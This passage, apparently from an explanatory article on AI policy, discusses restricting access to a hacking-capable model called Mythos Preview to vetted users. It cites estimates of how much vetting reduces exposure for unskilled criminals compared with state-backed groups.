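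This objection applies much less to testing than to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. A developer can test often and still keep the model available to people who repair software. Anterola and colleagues estimate that, to bring the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. They suggest that limiting access to vetted users might achieve this.

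Vetting works best against unskilled criminals, who would struggle to pass as a security company. The researchers guess that it cuts exposure to 0.1% of the public level for the least skilled attackers, but only to 9% for state-backed groups, which can set up a convincing front. State-backed groups are also best able to use a model that hacks well but plans badly.
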